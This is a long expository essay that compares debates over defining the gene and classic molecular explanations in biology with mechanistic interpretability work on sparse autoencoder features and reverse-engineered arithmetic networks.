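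Gerstein and colleagues considered abandoning the concept of the gene but decided to revise it. They wanted a definition that kept existing genes as genes and let people count them. They defined a gene as all the stretches of genetic sequence that encode a related group of functional products, which may share some of those stretches. To apply the definition, a biologist traces each finished product back to the DNA that encodes it, then groups the products whose DNA overlaps, treating proteins and RNAs separately. In their worked example, a region yields five proteins and one functional RNA. Some of the proteins use segments A, B and C in various combinations, so these segments form one gene, even if no segment appears in every protein. Segments D and E encode proteins that share no coding DNA, so they are two more genes. The RNA is a fourth gene, although some of its DNA also encodes protein.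 The definition excludes regulatory sequences, which control when a cell makes the products, partly because they can lie very far from the gene.

This did not settle the matter. The year before, 25 bioinformatics researchers had debated for two days to produce a definition, which *Beyond the Gene* (2007) quotes to show how hard agreement had become. *Open questions* (2018) reported that biologists still disagreed about how many protein-coding genes humans have, even when they used the same definition.

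### Genes for traits and genes for sequences

Part of the confusion comes from using one word for two things. The philosopher Lenny Moss argued in *What Genes Can't Do* (2003) that biologists had merged two concepts, which he called Gene-P and Gene-D. A Gene-P is defined by the trait it predicts. People can speak of a gene for blue eyes in this sense, but no DNA sequence contains instructions for a blue pigment, since blue eyes are eyes with little brown pigment in the iris. A Gene-D is defined by its molecular sequence. It specifies a product, but what the product does for the organism depends on many other things. Kaplan (2003), reviewing the book, summarised Moss's view by calling the two concepts "independently legitimate but jointly incoherent". The mistake is to believe in a physical object that codes for a trait. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, Moss held that no such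 gene exists.

That seems too strong for sickle-cell anaemia, where biologists know the sequence, the trait and most of the steps between them. But it is a fair warning for cases where someone has found a correlation with a trait and assumes the rest of the explanation will follow.

In *Genes Made Molecular* (1994), Waters had already proposed that molecular biologists use a single concept, that of a gene *for* a linear sequence in some product at some stage of its production. Suppose a gene has three exons, and muscle cells use all three while liver cells skip the middle one. The gene for the initial RNA copy is the whole stretch, including the introns. The gene for the muscle protein is the three exons, and the gene for the liver protein is two of them. The apparent disagreement disappears once a biologist specifies the product and the cells. This concept does not cover traits, which Waters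 addressed separately in his account of how differences in genes cause differences in organisms.

Waters's concept is precise, but it gives no single count of genes. It also has exceptions, because some cells alter the letters of an RNA after copying it from DNA, so the DNA alone does not determine the product's sequence. Still, it explains how biologists who would define "gene" differently can work together without much trouble.

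For many traits, no single gene predicts much. Twin studies suggest that about 80 per cent of the variation in human height is heritable. The first three large searches for the variants behind it found 54 places in the genome that together explained about 5 per cent of the variation, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. A larger study in 2010 raised the count to 180, but these explained only about 10 per cent, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* (2025). In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants, each a difference in a single letter of DNA. In people of European ancestry, these account for nearly all the heritability that common variants of this type can explain, but the map is much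 less complete for everyone else. *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities* calls height the most extreme reported case of many genes influencing one trait.

The units in the height study were well defined. Each variant has a known position, and anyone can check which letter a person has there. But the study could not provide a short explanation of why one person is taller than another. A model's behaviour might similarly depend on thousands of features with small effects. If so, even a perfect dictionary of features would not make the behaviour easy to explain.

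### From neurons to latents

Interpretability researchers first hoped to use the neuron as their unit. It has a fixed place in the network, and anyone can record its activation. But most neurons respond to several unrelated things, as with the three that reacted to "social security", so researchers turned to directions in the activation space. Small models of word meaning had already provided evidence for such directions. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that if they took the list of numbers representing "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", the result was close to the one for "queen", which suggested that the model had a direction for gender.

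A space contains infinitely many directions, however, and researchers need some way to choose among them. An SAE makes the choice by minimising

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda S(f),$$

where $x$ is the original list of activations, $\hat{x}$ the SAE's reconstruction, $f$ the latents' coefficients, $S$ a penalty for using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ the weight of that penalty. Researchers then look at the texts on which each latent is active and give it a name. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, recalls the best-known example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in a Claude model in 2024. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the activations strongly in that direction, the model would talk about nothing else and even claimed to be the bridge. Grindrod notes that such demonstrations usually require a stronger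 push than the model would ever receive in normal use.

Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, and that number affects what the latents represent. In one SAE, a single latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three such latents, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encoded text. This is called *splitting*, and it is not necessarily a fault, since zoologists also divide a genus into species when they have more specimens.

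*Absorption* is more troublesome. An SAE may have a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for the word "lion". Activating both on "lion" incurs a larger penalty than activating one, so training can build the first-letter information into the "lion" latent and leave the general latent inactive on that word. Someone who watched only the general latent would conclude that the model had not represented the first letter of "lion". The name "starts with L" would fit nearly every example they looked at, and they would have no reason to expect the exceptions.

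### Testing for canonical units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would find the right list of features. The paper calls a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members cannot be divided further). The tests used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

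To test completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent held information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and adding the latent counted it twice. They could predict the result fairly well from the latent's cosine similarity to those in the smaller SAE, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Latents whose similarity to everything in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 were below that threshold when compared with the SAE half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. Splitting therefore accounts for only part of what a larger dictionary adds, because smaller dictionaries also leave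 information out.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 directions in another SAE's dictionary. The meta-SAE had a dictionary of 2,304 items and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into items for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers also gave a language model descriptions of the items in one latent's decomposition and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

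The penalty for activating many latents at once helps explain this. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough, but an SAE must activate two of them for a blue square. With nine latents, one for each combination, it needs to activate only one. In a large SAE, the penalty therefore favours merging simple features as well as dividing broad ones.

The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomic units. The meta-SAE captured only about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions it was rebuilding, so the Einstein latent may contain something specific to Einstein that the decomposition missed. Even if a direction can be written as a sum, the network may not compute with the parts. Leask and colleagues claim only that training larger SAEs is unlikely to find canonical units, not that such units don't exist. They advise researchers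 to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Researchers at least choose dictionary size deliberately. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the size fixed and changed only the seed, which determines the random numbers from which training starts. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. They then paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the directions that activate latents or the directions that latents write, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both comparisons.

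When Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia from different random seeds, the SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. After they trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings, such as one for "the" and similar words in legal and other formal language. A researcher with a single SAE would therefore miss many interpretable latents that another seed would have produced.

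These results surprised people partly because *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to that paper's smaller dictionaries and older type of SAE. Newer types such as TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, were less consistent across seeds. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had started every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same seed, so the good matches other researchers had found between layers of those models probably depended on that choice.

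The most thorough reply so far comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75 per cent, well above Paulo and Belrose's figure, although the two are not directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a dictionary half the size, and they compared only the directions that latents write. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The proportions depended on the type of SAE:

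| Type of SAE | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the SAEs that reconstruct the network's activations better are less consistent. More training does not remove the inconsistency, since the share of TopK latents that were unstable levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

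Unstable latents mattered less. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four unstable latents for every stable one, but deleting the stable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

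They also found that, although individual unstable latents rarely came back, together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Different sets of directions can describe the same region, just as a surveyor can describe any point in a field by its distances north and east of a corner or by its distances along two diagonals. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can make latents unstable by training SAEs on artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the directions they found in the plane changed from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues are careful not to say that this mechanism produces all the unstable latents in real models.

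If they are right, the better unit in such regions would be the plane or subspace, and asking which single directions inside it are real would be a mistake. Other work also moves away from matching individual directions. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve equations from physics. Latents from different SAE seeds matched poorly, with an average similarity of about 0.35, but a measure of how localised causal influence was stayed stable when the networks were retrained. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes also testing whether removing each latent in a matched pair has the same effect on the network's output. In DINOv2, an image model, more pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6. It remains open whether a latent that passes would also keep its name in the other dictionary.

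### Why geneticists could manage without a settled unit

Each definition of the gene came with an experiment that could show that a biologist's claim was wrong. Morgan's group counted flies, Beadle and Tatum tested which nutrients a mould needed, and Benzer checked whether viruses grew. Most of the results survived later changes in the definition. Two geneticists who disagreed about what a gene was could still agree on whether two mutations lay in the same cistron by testing it.

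Latents are not tied to experiments in the same way. They are learned to reconstruct activations with only a few active at a time, and researchers interpret them afterwards. The usual check is to have a language model describe a latent and test whether the description predicts when it is active. Gerasimov and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 with random weights. The descriptions could still score well even though the model had learned nothing, but hardly any latents were stable across seeds. Retraining and ablation are therefore better candidates for the role of Benzer's tests, because a latent can fail them. Researchers could require both now, before anyone settles what a feature is.

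DNA also gave geneticists a shared reference. When biologists disagree about where a gene ends, they are disagreeing about positions in a sequence that all of them can read. A network offers a partial equivalent, since everyone who studies GPT-2 has the same weights and activation space and can therefore compare latents from different SAEs. But DNA is made of discrete nucleotides, and Benzer's subdivision of the gene ended when it reached a single one. Activation space has no such units. Nobody has found an SAE size at which latents stop splitting, and an unstable region may have no preferred directions. The shared reference also applies only within one model, whereas geneticists could apply much of what they learned from one species to another, because living things use nearly the same genetic code and inherited many of their genes from common ancestors.

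The old and new definitions of the gene also agreed on most cases, and the arguments were about the rest. Gerstein and colleagues required this agreement of their definition, which gives the same answer as the older ones for a simple gene with one product. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30 per cent for Llama suggests that dictionaries have no comparably large set of features in common. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that they do, at least in GPT-2, and that the shared features contain most of what matters for the model's predictions. But Gerasimov and colleagues' figures come mainly from small models, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less, so it is too early to say which is true of the models people actually use.

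Moss's warning applies here almost unchanged. A researcher who calls something a "deception latent" has usually observed that it is active on text about deception, which makes it a predictor, like a Gene-P. It is also a direction whose effects on later layers can be measured without knowing its name. Further experiments are needed to show whether pushing along that direction makes the model deceive anyone, and whether the model uses it when it does deceive. Biologists often spent years tracing a predictor of a disease to a sequence and then finding out what the sequence does, and giving the predictor and the sequence the same name did not help them do either.

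Geneticists did not need a complete list of genes to explain sickle-cell anaemia, which they did decades before anyone sequenced the human genome, and they still lack an agreed count of human genes. Some of the interest in SAEs came from the hope, which Paulo and Belrose trace to earlier papers, that researchers could enumerate every feature in a model and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. That would require knowing that the list is complete. SAEs don't provide such a list, because each dictionary omits latents that another contains and their reconstructions leave part of the activations unexplained. The history of the gene is good evidence that people can learn a great deal with an imperfect unit, but it contains no example of a guarantee that nothing is missing.

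## Two genetic switches explained down to their molecules

Sickle-cell anaemia starts with one altered unit of DNA, so biologists could explain it by following a single chain of effects. Other problems were harder because several genes control one another and a cell can switch between two behaviours. Biologists solved two such problems almost completely, one in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and one in a virus that infects it. These are probably biology's best examples of explaining a system's behaviour by its parts. Their nearest counterparts in machine learning are small networks that researchers trained to do arithmetic and then reverse-engineered.

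### Inferring a repressor from mutants

*E. coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, but it makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only when some is present. François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained this control in *Genetic Regulatory Mechanisms in the Synthesis of Proteins* (1961). They worked from mutants and crosses, as Morgan's group had with flies, and had never seen the molecules responsible.

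Some mutants could not make a working form of the enzyme that splits lactose, because a gene called *z* was damaged. Others made the enzyme all the time, and most of these had damage in a nearby gene, *i*. Jacob and Monod joined Arthur Pardee to find out what *i* does. When bacteria mate, the donor passes DNA to the recipient but very little else. Recipients in which neither gene worked received working copies of both from normal donors, and they began making the enzyme within minutes, even without lactose. After an hour or two they stopped, unless the researchers added an inducer, a chemical that turns production on as lactose does. The *i* gene therefore had to produce something that accumulates slowly and blocks production. Jacob and Monod called it the repressor.

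A rarer class of always-on mutants had damage in the *operator*, a short stretch of DNA next to *z*. Jacob and Monod bred bacteria with two copies of the whole region to see how the operator differed from *i*.

| First copy | Second copy | When the cell makes working enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| Normal *i*, damaged *z* | Damaged *i*, normal *z* | Only with an inducer |
| Damaged operator, normal *z* | Normal operator, damaged *z* | Always |
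| Damaged operator, damaged *z* | Normal operator, normal *z* | Only with an inducer |

One working copy of *i* controls a *z* gene on a different piece of DNA, so the product of *i* must travel through the cell. An operator affects only the genes beside it, as expected if the repressor attaches there. Jacob and Monod concluded that the repressor binds to the operator and prevents the cell from copying the neighbouring genes into RNA, and that an inducer makes the repressor detach. They named the operator and the genes it controls an *operon*.

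Jacob and Monod got the logic right, but they suspected that the repressor was RNA. Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it in 1966 and found that it was a protein. Biologists also discovered a second control, an activator protein that increases enzyme production when the bacterium is short of glucose.

### A virus with two ways of life

Lambda is a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. After entering a cell, it either multiplies and bursts the cell (lysis) or inserts its DNA into the bacterial chromosome and lies dormant for many generations. Ultraviolet light can end the dormancy. Mark Ptashne, who isolated lambda's repressor in 1967, gave the standard account of this switch in *A Genetic Switch* (1986).

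The switch depends on two proteins, CI and Cro. Their genes lie close together and point in opposite directions, with three operator sites between them, O<sub>R</sub>1, O<sub>R</sub>2 and O<sub>R</sub>3. CI molecules bind in pairs. A pair binds most strongly to O<sub>R</sub>1 and helps a second pair attach at O<sub>R</sub>2, an effect called *cooperative binding*. Together the two pairs stop the cell from copying the *cro* gene into RNA, while the pair at O<sub>R</sub>2 also promotes copying of the *cI* gene. CI thus maintains its own supply, and the phage stays dormant. Cro binds most strongly to O<sub>R</sub>3, where it blocks *cI*.

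Damage to the cell's DNA activates a bacterial protein, RecA, which causes CI molecules to cut themselves in two. As CI runs out, O<sub>R</sub>1 and O<sub>R</sub>2 empty and the cell starts to make Cro. Cro then occupies O<sub>R</sub>3 and stops the cell from making more CI, and lysis follows.

Ackers, Johnson and Shea (1982), in *Quantitative Model for Gene Regulation by λ Phage Repressor*, turned this account into a calculation. Each of the three sites is either empty or holds a pair of CI molecules, so there are eight possible arrangements. If arrangement $s$ has $n_s$ pairs bound and a binding free energy of $\Delta G_s$, its probability is

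$$p_s = \frac{x^{n_s}\,e^{-\Delta G_s/RT}}{\sum_r x^{n_r}\,e^{-\Delta G_r/RT}},$$

where $x$ is the concentration of free CI pairs, $R$ the gas constant, $T$ the temperature, and the sum runs over all eight arrangements. The cell can copy *cro* only when O<sub>R</sub>1 and O<sub>R</sub>2 are both empty. Let $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ be the binding strengths of the three sites, and $\omega$ the factor by which cooperation favours two neighbouring pairs. (A pair at O<sub>R</sub>2 can cooperate with only one neighbour at a time.) Then

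$$p_{\text{free}} = \frac{1+K_3x}{1+(K_1+K_2+K_3)x+(\omega K_1K_2+\omega K_2K_3+K_1K_3)x^2+\omega K_1K_2K_3x^3}.$$

Cooperation keeps *cro* off more tightly and makes the response to losing CI steeper. With the illustrative values $K_1 = 10$, $K_2 = K_3 = 1$ and $\omega = 25$, the chance that *cro* is free rises from 0.4 to 21 per cent as $x$ falls from 1 to 0.1, a 57-fold change. Without cooperation ($\omega = 1$), it would rise from 4.5 to 45 per cent, which is only tenfold.

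Ackers and colleagues used energies from experiments with purified CI and DNA to calculate how the genes would behave in a living cell. In 1985, Shea and Ackers added Cro and the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, which raised the number of arrangements to 40.

### What biologists found afterwards

The calculation covered three sites, but lambda has another three about 2,400 letters of DNA away. Ian Dodd and colleagues reported in 2001 that CI molecules at the two places join up and pull the DNA between them into a loop. The loop helps CI occupy O<sub>R</sub>3 and so limit its own production at the concentrations present in dormant phages, whereas on the older account CI did this only at higher concentrations. Additional sites had already been found to matter in the lac operon, which has two weaker operators besides the main one. Stefan Oehler and colleagues found in 1990 that destroying both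 weaker ones made repression more than 50 times weaker.

Other experiments tested which details of the switch were essential. In the standard account, the switch depends heavily on CI and Cro preferring opposite ends of the row of sites. Little, Shepley and Wert (1999), in *Robustness of a Gene Regulatory Circuit*, made phages in which O<sub>R</sub>1 and O<sub>R</sub>3 had the same sequence, so neither protein could prefer one to the other. These phages could still lie dormant and switch to lysis, although the thresholds and the stability of the dormant state changed. Atsumi and Little later replaced both proteins with repressors from other bacterial systems. They obtained phages that behaved much like lambda, even though the substitute for CI neither promotes its own production nor binds cooperatively. The molecular account was right about how natural lambda works, but several of its most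 admired features improve the switch without being essential to it.

The switch also explains how a phage stays dormant and how it leaves dormancy, but not which course a newly arrived phage takes. That depends on further proteins, and genetically identical cells can meet different fates. Arkin, Ross and McAdams showed in a 1998 simulation that chance could produce such differences, because some of the molecules are so scarce that the timing of single reactions matters. But some of the variation that had looked like noise came from properties of the cell that nobody had measured. St-Pierre and Endy found in 2008 that larger cells were more likely to burst. In 2010 Lanying Zeng and colleagues followed individual phages under a microscope, and their results fitted a model in which each phage in a cell takes one course or the other independently, and the cell survives only if all of them go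 dormant.

### Building a switch from the explanation

If two proteins that repress each other are enough to make a switch, it should be possible to build one from unrelated parts. Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000) did so in *Construction of a Genetic Toggle Switch in Escherichia coli*. In its symmetric form, their model describes the concentrations $u$ and $v$ of two repressors:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{a}{1+v^2} - u, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{a}{1+u^2} - v.$$

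The constant $a$ is the fastest rate at which the cell can make either protein. The first term falls as the other protein accumulates, and the second is loss through breakdown and cell growth. The exponent 2 represents cooperativity.

In a steady state both rates are zero, so $u(1+v^2) = a$ and $v(1+u^2) = a$. Subtracting one from the other gives $(u-v)(1-uv) = 0$, which leaves two possibilities. If $u = v$, then $u + u^3 = a$, and for $a = 10$ the solution is $(2, 2)$. If $uv = 1$, then $u + v = a$, so

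$$u = \frac{a \pm \sqrt{a^2-4}}{2},$$

which for $a = 10$ gives $(9.90, 0.10)$ and $(0.10, 9.90)$. These two states are stable. The state at $(2, 2)$ is not, because a small excess of one protein there represses the other and so grows. The square root requires $a$ to be greater than 2, and at 2 or below only the state with equal amounts remains. Replacing the exponent 2 with 1 also leaves a single state, whatever the value of $a$, so the switch needs some form of cooperativity as well as mutual repression.

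Gardner and colleagues used the lac repressor and, in most versions, a heat-sensitive form of lambda's CI. A chemical inducer switched the cells into one state by disabling the lac repressor, and temporary heating switched them into the other. The cells stayed in the first state for many hours after the researchers removed the inducer. One of the six versions did not have two stable states, which the model allows for if one repressor is too weak. The results show that mutual repression is sufficient for a switch, but the earlier experiments on lambda were necessary to show that lambda itself works this way.

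### A network that adds on a circle

The neural network that researchers have explained most completely adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, as if counting around a clock face with 113 hours. It is a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), which Nanda, Chan and colleagues describe in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low for around 10,000 passes through the data and then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

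The network turns each number into an angle. For a few frequencies $k$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, its first layer converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into their sines and cosines, and its middle layers combine these with school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$
$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) + \cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$

The output layer then scores each candidate answer $c$ with a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies. At the right answer, every cosine equals 1.

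The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Suppose the inputs are 100 and 30, so the answer is 17. The wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as 17, but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The network's weights and activations rose and fell periodically with the inputs, nearly all at the five frequencies. The map from neurons to answers needed only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency, and replacing them with their formulas raised the prediction error by only 3 per cent. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything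 else cut the error by 70 per cent.

The explanation also showed why the network improved so suddenly. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only its five frequencies at earlier stages of training. This measure started to improve well before accuracy on new pairs did. The network had built most of its circuit by about pass 9,400, and its accuracy jumped when training then removed the memorised answers. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a coarser description of grokking. It applies methods from statistical physics to networks that learn the same kind of sum, merging neurons into blocks and tracking how strongly the blocks interact.

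Zhong and colleagues found that different training settings could produce a circuit that averages the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025). Zhong and colleagues called this circuit the Pizza and the angle-adding one the Clock, and found both in a single network. McCracken and colleagues argue that the two are versions of one more abstract method. It resembles identifying a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. In the networks, each neuron picks out a set of roughly equivalent numbers that includes the answer, and the output layer finds the number that all the sets contain. Like Kitcher's account of paired chromosomes, this description drops details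 that vary from case to case and keeps the ones that explain the result, although McCracken and colleagues reached it by examining neurons.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Addition on a clock face is an example of a *group*, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them so that every combination can be undone. Another group consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order can change the result.

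Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine rearrangements, and explained them with a generalised version of the trigonometric algorithm. Mathematicians can assign each member $g$ of a group a matrix $\rho(g)$, so that multiplying matrices gives the same results as combining members. Such an assignment is a *representation*, and for clock addition the matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by

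$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$ and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

Chughtai and colleagues' evidence resembled that for addition. Two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. The researchers could recover the product matrices from the hidden neurons almost exactly, and removing the main one made the network perform worse than guessing. Networks trained from different random seeds learned different representations, so a full account of one network was not enough to tell which representations another had learned.

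Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and task, but found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. Instead, nearly every neuron responded the same way to all the rearrangements within a family, called a *coset*. One coset contains every rearrangement that moves the object in the fifth place to the first.

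A neuron can detect this family by matching two places. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the object in the fifth place to place $k$, and the second moves the object in place $m$ to the first place. Together they move the fifth object to the first place exactly when $k = m$. The neuron assigns each possible $k$ a different number from 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and assigns the same value of $m$ the opposite number, so the two numbers cancel only when $k = m$. With neurons for all 25 pairs of places, the network can identify any rearrangement.

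Stander and colleagues tested their account by altering the network. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to zero, while reversing both left it unchanged, since the numbers still cancel. They also replaced the neurons' nonlinear function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that makes negative values positive. If their account is right, this should reduce the error, because a neuron would then respond to every mismatch. The error did fall. They argued that the matrix account could not explain this, and that the outputs resembled traces only because the network in effect counts the cosets that the answer and each candidate share.

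Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how they combine. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues identified shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, and each neuron's weights depend on a pair of these vectors. Many rearrangements leave a given vector where it is, which is why a neuron responds the same way to a whole coset. The new account also explained why networks usually favour one of two equally large representations, a puzzle from the first paper. The favoured one has a set of 5 vectors and needs at least 25 neurons, while the other has 10 vectors and needs 100.

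Wu and colleagues then tried to turn each explanation into a proof that a network is accurate. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised network, confirms that this one gives the right answers, and calculates how far the real network could differ from it. If the explanation is vague, the possible difference is too large for the program to guarantee any accuracy. They tried this on 100 networks. Using the coset explanation, the program could guarantee nothing for any of them. Using the new explanation, it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45, and took about a third of the time needed to check every input. It still guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these did not fit the new explanation.

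They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and got similar results. Passing those tests was therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than it had seemed. A failed proof is also weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because the translation from an informal explanation to a program may have been too pessimistic.

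More recent work approaches the question by studying training. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training almost always drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, one that does not split into smaller ones. The neuron also ends up using that representation's matrices in an especially simple form, which agrees with the formula that Wu and colleagues found. Unlike the networks in dispute, the networks covered by the proof square their neurons' inputs and are trained on every possible pair. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that similar networks learn representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group. The dispute is closer to a resolution, but about half of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained still lack a verified explanation.

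### Why these explanations succeeded

In each of these cases, researchers could say exactly what they wanted to explain. A bacterium makes an enzyme or doesn't, a phage stays dormant or bursts the cell, and a sum has one right answer. Researchers could also test the arithmetic networks on every input. But nobody can list all the possible inputs to a large language model, or write down the function it ought to compute. The most direct way to confirm an explanation is to check it on every input, and Wu and colleagues note that real-world networks have too many inputs for that.

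Lambda's switch and the addition network also had few important parts, and these were fairly separate. Ackers and colleagues reproduced the switch's main properties with a model of one protein and three sites, and most of the network's neurons worked at a single frequency. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger networks divide no more naturally into attention heads than into neurons, and that the instability of SAE latents suggests researchers have not yet found a better division.

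They also had a suitable theory before they started. Chemists knew how to calculate binding from energies, and mathematicians had long since worked out the representations of groups. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how much the choice of mathematics matters. Networks can learn to multiply on a clock face as well as add. Earlier researchers analysed multiplication with the mathematics of addition, found a dense mixture of frequencies, and took the method to be far less interpretable. But when the clock has a prime number of hours, every nonzero number is a power of one base number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. The paper reordered the numbers by exponent and found that the network uses much the same method as for addition. For most of what language models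 do, there is no established theory to suggest the right ordering.

Some tasks that language models perform meet some of these conditions. Addition has a known right answer even in a model with billions of parameters, and researchers can test a proposed mechanism on as many sums as they like. But the parts that add may also do other things, and the apparent carry in Llama 3.1 showed how easily a plausible variable can pass a test. After studying single switches, biologists catalogued wiring patterns and simulated a whole cell, which raised difficulties that the lambda switch had not.

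Stander and colleagues found the work hard despite the advantages they listed, including a small model, access to every input and a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly. Biologists studying lambda had no such access, and their progress was slow partly because molecules were hard to see. The two teams that disagreed about group multiplication had complete access to their networks, so limited access did not cause their dispute. They gave different explanations, and each explanation survived the ablations that its proponents had chosen.

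## Testing methods of analysis on a radio and a microprocessor

The teams that disagreed about group multiplication had no known answer to check their results against. Researchers can test a method of analysis by trying it on something people already understand. A biologist proposed testing his field's methods on a radio, and two neuroscientists tested theirs on a microprocessor. Interpretability researchers now test their methods on networks they build to a known design.

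### Repairing a radio

Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. His field was producing about 10,000 papers a year, yet biologists seemed to understand the process less as they learned more facts about it. A mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. So in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio. It had about a hundred parts, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

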